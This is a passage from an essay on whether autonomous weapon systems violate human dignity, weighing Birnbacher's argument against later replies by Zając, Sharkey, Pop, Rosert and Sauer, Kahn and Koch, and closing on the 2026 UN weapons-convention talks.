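If autonomy does not in itself violate dignity, much of the case for or against AWS depends on how their effects compare with those of the alternatives. Birnbacher discusses several of these effects, but he is not a consequentialist about everything. On his theory, only rights of the same kind can outweigh the rights that come with dignity, so an army could not justify terrorising one town by a modest military benefit elsewhere.

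Civilian deaths are the easiest effect to count. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks*, published in November 2026, recorded at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October. Long-range missiles and drones caused more than half of these casualties, short-range drones 19 per cent and glide bombs 18 per cent. By that measure, short-range drones and glide bombs do about equal harm. But a drone that follows cyclists and waits outside houses also restricts daily life in ways that a casualty count does not measure, which is a good reason to count dread separately.

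Short-range drones are also killing more civilians. They killed 418 in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, 200 more than in the same months of 2025, according to UN figures in Teknisk Ukeblad's *FN melder om kraftig økning i sivile tap i Ukraina* (2026). As supporters of AWS might hope, better targeting could reduce the number of civilians killed by mistake, but not the number killed intentionally.

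Compassion is harder to assess. Zając, citing the last page of Birnbacher's chapter, says that algorithms are unlikely to reproduce the human tendency towards mercy. Machines would also lack cruelty, and the Kherson pilots show that human control is little guarantee of mercy. Even so, a state that relies on people has to find enough who are willing. Zając acknowledges that AWS would never refuse a legal but immoral order, which removes one obstacle to unjust wars. He treats this as a concern about consequences that can be stated without the word "dignity".

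Birnbacher himself raises a prospect that points the other way. If machines replaced soldiers altogether, war might come to resemble "fights between chess computers of different origin", or matches between teams of football robots built by rival universities. Zając cannot imagine a development in military technology that would do more for human dignity, though he calls it distant and uncertain. It would mainly save soldiers, so it belongs in the assessment even if their dignity does not. But a government whose machines had lost might not surrender, and if it fought on, the winner's machines would be facing people. In Ukraine, both armies have large numbers of drones and use them against people as well as against other drones.

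Sharkey explains that Tamburrini distinguishes narrow consequentialist arguments like Arkin's, which consider only what happens on the battlefield, from wide ones, which also consider the effects on peace. Leaders who do not expect their own soldiers to die lose a major reason not to start a war. Tamburrini also fears that swarms of AWS could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could retaliate, which would weaken deterrence and make striking first more attractive.

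The two calculations can give opposite results. If AWS halved the civilian deaths in an average war but made wars three times as frequent, civilian deaths would rise by half. Removing soldiers from danger is what makes Birnbacher's robot matches appealing, but it is also why Tamburrini expects more wars.

Nobody has reliable figures for either effect. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* accepts that the objection about more frequent wars is pressing, but argues that its supporters overlook how hard it is to calculate whether going to war is proportionate, and that they confuse this with the precision of the weapons. Tamburrini notes in a set of lecture slides that the wide argument covers destabilizing uses of AWS even when they kill nobody, but leaves out lethal uses that destabilize nothing. An AWS circling one village in a small, long-running war might therefore fall outside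 the wide argument. Birnbacher's argument from dread would still apply there, so an opponent of the weapons has reason to use both arguments.

### What follows for a ban

In *On banning autonomous weapons systems* (2016), Tamburrini argued that the technical obstacles to distinction and proportionality gave "overwhelming support" to a moratorium on developing, producing and deploying these weapons, at least until the technology was mature enough to comply with international humanitarian law. He then considered a permanent ban on the basis of the weapons' wider effects on peace.

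Readers of Birnbacher's chapter disagree about what it implies for a ban. Zając describes it as a critical review of the major dignity arguments with a "permissivist" conclusion, and lists it as a decisive rejection of those arguments. Sharkey, who supports a ban, stresses that Birnbacher acknowledges the many risks and problems of autonomous weapons and disputes only particular claims about dignity. She uses his list of rights to argue that the weapons could limit freedom, reduce quality of life and cause suffering, and she counts these effects among the ways they threaten dignity.

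Much of the disagreement comes from the word "permissivist", which Zając applies to thinkers who find "no specific moral fault" with AWS. Birnbacher fits that description if a specific fault is one that only autonomous weapons have, because he thinks piloted drones and missiles can violate dignity in the same way. But he also holds that AWS can make civilian life unbearable, so the label is wrong if it means that he finds them morally unobjectionable. Zając's optimism about weapons that would spare civilians and empty the front lines of people goes further than anything he quotes from Birnbacher.

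The two readers' accounts indicate that Birnbacher thinks human dignity does not justify banning AWS merely because a machine selects the target. Neither reports that he called for a ban or recommended the weapons. Harm to civilians could still justify a ban, but its supporters would have to show that AWS cause more dread or more deaths than the piloted drones and artillery armies would keep using. Otherwise, they would have to accept that the same argument counts against those weapons too.

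## Replies and the treaty debate, 2018–2026

Opponents of AWS had two obvious replies to Birnbacher's chapter. They could argue that soldiers have dignity too, or explain more precisely how a machine affects the dignity of the person it kills. Since 2018, several writers have tried one or both, and others have argued that neither works.

### Whether dignity singles out AWS

Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, tested two theories of dignity in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. The first bases dignity on the special value human beings have because they can govern themselves. Killing people against their will ends that capacity, but this is equally true of killing by missile, air strike or rifle. Pop found nothing in this theory, or in the literature, to explain why AWS should be worse.

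However, Pop's test simplifies Kant. She explains that Kant meant the capacity to act on universal moral principles, but her test uses the freedom to make one's own choices instead. A Kantian could accept that every weapon destroys a person's freedom and still hold that only some weapons treat the person as a thing. But that Kantian would have to explain how those weapons do this, and Pop is right that the writers she quotes mostly don't.

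The second theory comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that dignity was once the rank of nobles and that modern societies have extended it to everyone. On this view, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. Pop objects that animals and viruses would then violate the dignity of the people they kill, and that someone would have to explain why an intelligent machine must rank below a human being. The point about viruses is easy to answer, because the insult could come from the commander who sent the machine, just as a nobleman beaten by a rival's servants would have blamed the rival. But commanders also send missiles, so this answer does not single out AWS. Pop adds that opponents of AWS do not usually argue from rank.

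Pop concluded that people in this debate should stop using the concept of dignity until they agree on what it means. She thus supports Birnbacher's complaint that dignity serves as a conversation stopper, and his view that a weapon's autonomy does not in itself violate anyone's dignity. But Birnbacher would not have dropped the concept, since he used a narrow version of it to explain what dread does to civilians.

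Sharkey also kept the concept of dignity. She considered three positions: that all war offends against dignity, that any weapon causing extreme suffering or humiliation does, and that AWS do so in a way no other weapon does. She attributed the second to Birnbacher and reached a similar conclusion, that AWS compromise human dignity but so do other weapons and some uses of robots in the care of old people. For that reason, and because people disagree so much about what dignity is, she judged dignity "not the most compelling" reason for a ban.

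Sharkey preferred a technical argument for a ban. She thought that AWS could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and saw no good reason to expect that programming or training would give machines moral understanding. She can consistently want a ban while accepting, as she does, much of Birnbacher's view of dignity. But her case depends largely on a forecast about technology, and machines have become much better at interpreting images and situations since then.

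### Putting dignity first

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer drew the opposite conclusion in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Campaigners had won treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by showing that these weapons harm civilians and soldiers alike, and the campaign against AWS adopted the same argument. Rosert and Sauer shared the worry about civilians but warned that better technology could make the argument obsolete. They added that the argument might lead to only a partial ban, with states free to use AWS on the high seas or in zones without civilians. They wanted campaigners to put dignity first because soldiers have it too and the dignity argument has neither of these weaknesses.

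Critics had already called the dignity argument too vague, as in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). Rosert and Sauer replied that proportionality, unnecessary suffering and the concept of a civilian are vague too, and that IHL relies on all of them. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a commander told to avoid excessive civilian harm knows what to estimate, even if he estimates it poorly, but would not know what to do differently if told to respect the dignity of the soldiers he is about to kill. Rosert and Sauer answer that a human must make the decision, but that is the conclusion they set out to support.

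Rosert and Sauer also responded to the objection that a victim is equally dead whether a human or a machine made the decision. They said the difference matters for the victim because the machine reduces a person to a "data point". It matters even more for the society doing the killing, which risks losing touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed. Birnbacher could accept the claim about society as a prediction about consequences. The claim about the victim rests on what Rosert and Sauer call people's right to be recognised as human in death. That right is not on Birnbacher's list, so by his standards they would still have to show how it follows from the rights he lists.

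In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examines the victim's side more closely by separating two choices. A programmer decides that the weapon will attack enemy soldiers, and the machine then picks one soldier over another. The machine's choice may be hard to explain, but so are many deaths in war, as when a mortar crew fires at an enemy position and kills whoever happens to be there. The wrong also cannot be that the machine has no appreciation of life, since NATO's pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, never saw their targets and probably gave little thought to the value of each life below. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would favour pacifism, or none of them do. He thus argues for the verdict on soldiers that Birnbacher had reached by excluding them at the outset.

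One weakness of the mortar comparison is that a shell kills whoever is standing where it lands, while an AWS may kill a man because he matched a profile, and profiles can be insulting. Using software to pick out fighters by their ethnic features would mean treating them with contempt, even if they were all lawful targets. That would plausibly violate the first right on Birnbacher's list, the right against severe humiliation. But a profile that picks out people firing rifles does not seem insulting.

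### Zając's reduction

In 2020 Zając examined the dignity arguments one by one as they apply to soldiers. He assumed that the weapons comply with international humanitarian law, and asked whether each argument was really about something other than dignity.

Zając first answered the complaint that an algorithm's decisions are arbitrary because nobody deliberates. He argued that a process which reliably gives the results IHL requires must be responding to the considerations behind IHL, so it cannot be arbitrary. An arbitrary process would break the law, and the complaint would then be about compliance. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it is weaker against Asaro's view that a person must consider each killing. A machine that always convicted the right defendant would not be arbitrary either, yet many people would still want a trial. Zając's better reply is that enemy soldiers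 have never received anything like a trial in war.

Heyns had said that an AWS reduces its target to an object. Zając answered that soldiers attack one another as threats, and that a machine would have to do so less often because it has no life of its own to protect. It could take risks to wound or capture people whom a frightened soldier would shoot. He also rejected Sparrow's comparison with vermin, because nobody offers vermin the chance to surrender or gives them medical care.

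Two further arguments concern the killer's state of mind. The philosopher Duncan Purves and two co-authors argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons, and compared them to a sociopath who follows every rule of war. They said people would object to sending him into combat, so they should also object to sending a machine. Zając thinks people object because they could never be sure the sociopath would go on obeying the rules. If they could be sure, he argues, they would be objecting only to how the sociopath feels about what he does, which is a criticism of his character. Human Rights Watch held in 2018 that anyone who takes a life must truly understand its value. Zając doubts that more than a tiny fraction of soldiers in just wars have ever met this standard. He also says that enemies' rights concern how they are treated, not what their killers think.

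Zając applies Birnbacher's test to the people Birnbacher left out and mostly gets the same result. He departs from Birnbacher on one dignity argument, that machines show no mercy, which he cannot reduce to anything else.

### Mercy

Zając uses "mercy" to mean sparing an enemy whom the law allows one to kill. His main example is from the American Civil War. As the Confederates left Richmond, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant saw their army crowding across a bridge and chose not to bring up his artillery. He later said that he "had not the heart" to fire on beaten men, and that he hoped to capture them soon. Over the next week the men he had spared fought his troops desperately, and Grant worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Zając says that only great effort, luck and other people's decisions prevented this.

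Zając infers that mercy usually harms the merciful soldier's comrades. Grant at least knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his men at risk, but the privates whom AWS would replace have neither that knowledge nor that authority. He therefore expects acts of mercy by ordinary soldiers to do more harm than good on average, if their side is fighting for a just cause. He allows exceptions for wars like the First World War, in which both sides were in the wrong and sparing an exposed enemy could lead to a local truce.

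The example supports much less than this. One general's successful gamble is weak evidence about the average private. The risk Zając describes also depends on having human comrades at the front. If machines replaced them, as in the kind of war he has in mind, sparing an enemy would endanger few friendly soldiers. And a treaty has to cover every army, including those fighting for unjust causes. Zając says that soldiers on an unjust side should not be fighting at all. That is true, but it does not protect the people they are about to kill, and mercy from those soldiers nearly always does good.

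His second example comes from Paul Scharre, an American writer on autonomous weapons. Scharre's small unit was watching a village that was a centre of Taliban activity when the enemy used a six-year-old child as a spotter. The soldiers could kill the child, or abandon their mission and risk an attack by a much larger force. They did not consider killing the child an option. Without special instructions, an AWS would have treated the child like any other combatant.

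Zając accepts that this is a real problem, and extends it from child soldiers to "slave soldiers", whose own side threatens to kill them or their families. But he thinks armies could largely solve it. They could program the weapons to spare small people or to use non-lethal force, and soldiers working alongside the machines could take back control. He also expects AWS to make poorly trained conscripts useless, as the machine gun ended cavalry charges, so armies would send fewer of them to the front.

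A rule about height would probably have saved the child in Scharre's story, but it would not help in the next case nobody foresaw, whereas Scharre's soldiers needed no rule. The comparison with cavalry is also doubtful, because infantry went on attacking machine guns throughout the First World War. Zając also calls the problem uncommon, shortly after counting most or all of North Korea's soldiers as slave soldiers, and North Korea has one of the largest armies in the world. Even so, he may be right that mercy cannot justify a total ban, because a ban would also cover weapons that attack only submarines or radar stations, where there is seldom anyone to spare.

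Leveringhaus makes a stronger case for mercy by separating it from dignity. Soldiers have often refused to fire even under orders, but once an AWS has picked its target, nobody can reconsider. He thinks this is a loss even though the enemy soldier has no right to be spared, because killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. The drawback of this argument is that other benefits can outweigh mercy. Leveringhaus would accept the loss if AWS saved enough lives, but he puts the burden of proof on the weapons' defenders. Birnbacher, who also noted that machines would lack compassion, could agree with all of this without adding to his list of rights.

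### A standard that a machine could meet

Leonard Kahn, a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, turned the dignity argument around in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022). He set out four conditions that an attack in a just war must meet to show basic respect for human dignity:

1. the attack is militarily necessary;
2. it distinguishes combatants from non-combatants;
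3. it does not target non-combatants;
4. it keeps incidental harm to non-combatants to a minimum.

These conditions concern conduct, so a machine can meet them by acting as a responsible soldier would.

Kahn then imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only available soldiers would probably attack civilians, while an advanced AWS would almost certainly not. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to send the AWS, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities. In his last case, the officer also has disciplined soldiers, but the AWS is still better at sparing civilians. Kahn thinks dignity requires the officer to use the AWS even then, unless something else counts against it.

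Kahn grants for the sake of argument that sending a machine expresses contempt for enemy soldiers. But he distinguishes basic dignity, which torture and slavery violate, from non-basic dignity, and holds that protecting basic dignity always takes priority. He thinks exposing civilians to avoidable danger probably violates their basic dignity, while expressing contempt for soldiers probably affects only their non-basic dignity. If so, dignity sometimes forbids autonomous weapons and sometimes demands them, and it gives states a reason to develop them. Kahn acknowledged in July 2022 that autonomous weapons could be expected to do better than well-trained soldiers in few if any situations.

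Kahn's four conditions leave out proportionality. An attack that kills fifty villagers to destroy one lorry might keep incidental harm to the minimum possible and still be grossly excessive. The conditions also leave out dread, the harm that mattered most to Birnbacher. A weapon could meet all four in every attack and still keep villagers indoors for months. His ranking of the two kinds of dignity also needs more support, since Kahn admits that he states it "rather dogmatically".

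Kahn cites Birnbacher as an earlier critic of the case for a ban, and the two agree that what happens to civilians matters most. But unlike Birnbacher, Kahn also considers soldiers. He concludes that if dignity depends on what weapons do to people, and AWS someday do less harm than soldiers, then dignity will count in favour of AWS. Neither of Birnbacher's main readers drew this conclusion from the chapter.

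### Knowing that one is killing a person

Bernhard Koch, a Catholic ethicist in Hamburg, tried to explain what would still be wrong with such a weapon. His *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, a 2022 talk that he revised for publication in 2024, starts by conceding that there is nothing wrong with robots acting on human bodies. If a robot removed an appendix more safely than a surgeon, most people would choose the robot. Killing is different, he argues, because it is final and does not serve the person killed. The killer owes the victim at least an awareness of killing a human being. A machine without consciousness cannot be aware of this, or of any difference between killing a person and moving a pile of stones.

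Koch says the wrong lies in using a technology that bypasses this awareness. But a commander who launches an AWS against an enemy company knows that human beings will die, just as an artillery officer does. To distinguish the two cases, Koch has to treat the machine as the killer, which had already caused difficulties for Sparrow. The argument would also no longer apply to a machine that became conscious, even if it killed in exactly the same way.

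Koch acknowledges that his argument relies on a moral intuition and probably stands on "shaky ground". He also sees a problem with Rosert and Sauer's complaint about data points, because other military systems reduce people to data in the same way, and states that already use those systems are unlikely to condemn them. He advises the campaign for a ban to give weight to other arguments, especially the security risks. Koch rejects Birnbacher's view of what violates dignity but largely shares his doubts about using the dignity argument in politics. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, takes the title phrase as the best description of the dignity objection, and so agrees with Koch about what the dispute concerns.

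In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) examine the system behind a killing rather than the killing alone. They accept that rage and fear cause many atrocities, but point out that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in systematic drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. Such systems put people into fixed categories and give them no chance to show they don't belong there. Renic and Schwarz argue that AWS work the same way, and that these weapons lower the moral status of their targets and weaken the conscience of those who kill.

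This is a better restatement than most because it makes a testable prediction, that armies using AWS will show less restraint. If they do, Birnbacher could count the results among the harms to people. The history is weaker evidence for this prediction than it first appears. Kitchener's army consisted of human beings, and its categories were brutal because its commanders had decided to clear out the civilian population.

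Other recent work repeats the older positions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, presents both the view that delegating the decision to kill violates dignity "regardless of outcomes" and the argument that more precise weapons would save lives. *Autonomous weapons* (2025) stresses that sending machines into danger protects the lives and the physical and mental health of an army's own soldiers, whom Birnbacher excluded.

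### Dignity in the UN talks

Diplomats have used the dignity argument since early in the debate. Pop cites statements by Chile in 2015 and Costa Rica in 2016 at meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss AWS in Geneva. The argument has had less effect on what states agree on. In August 2018 the CCW expert group listed ten possible guiding principles. Rosert and Sauer counted five that were legal and none that mentioned dignity, although the group's report said that "ethical perspectives" should guide its work.

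One reason is that the CCW deals with IHL, in which dignity is a less familiar term than distinction or proportionality. Campaigners have tried to connect dignity to IHL through its Martens clause, which protects people in cases no treaty covers by appealing to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch devoted its 2018 report *Heed the Call* to this approach. Rosert and Sauer thought it worthwhile but feared it would start another legal dispute, because lawyers disagree about what the clause requires. They preferred to appeal directly to the public, citing polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Birnbacher would reply that the polls measure people's revulsion without showing that it is justified.

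In 2019 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus objected that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, and that something can be repugnant without being a proper subject for a legal ban.

Meaningful human control has been easier to negotiate over than dignity. It describes something that armies can do, and states can agree on it without agreeing on why it matters. Perišić (2025), a Croatian law professor, considers whether it could settle the dispute about dignity too. She points out that opponents of a complete ban do not necessarily think that AWS respect human dignity, since many prefer other solutions. Birnbacher's account suggests that human control would settle only part of the dispute. It would satisfy those who object to machines making the decision,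 but people can still be terrorised by weapons under human control, as the people of Kherson were by drones that human pilots controlled throughout.

Before the CCW conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference's states instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding, according to CNA's article of the same title (2026).

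The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The officials and campaigners whom ABC News quoted talked about binding law, atrocities and the slowness of diplomacy, but none mentioned dignity. One news story is weak evidence, though, and dignity has not disappeared from public debate. The question of what it means to honour the dignity of one's enemy came up that August in a Washington Examiner column, *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026).

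In 2019 Rosert and Sauer thought it quite likely that the issue would leave the CCW, as landmines and cluster munitions had, and that dignity would then carry more weight in bodies such as the UN General Assembly. The November decision extends the Geneva talks under the CCW for two more years. The convention has been ratified by 128 countries, any one of which can block an agreement.
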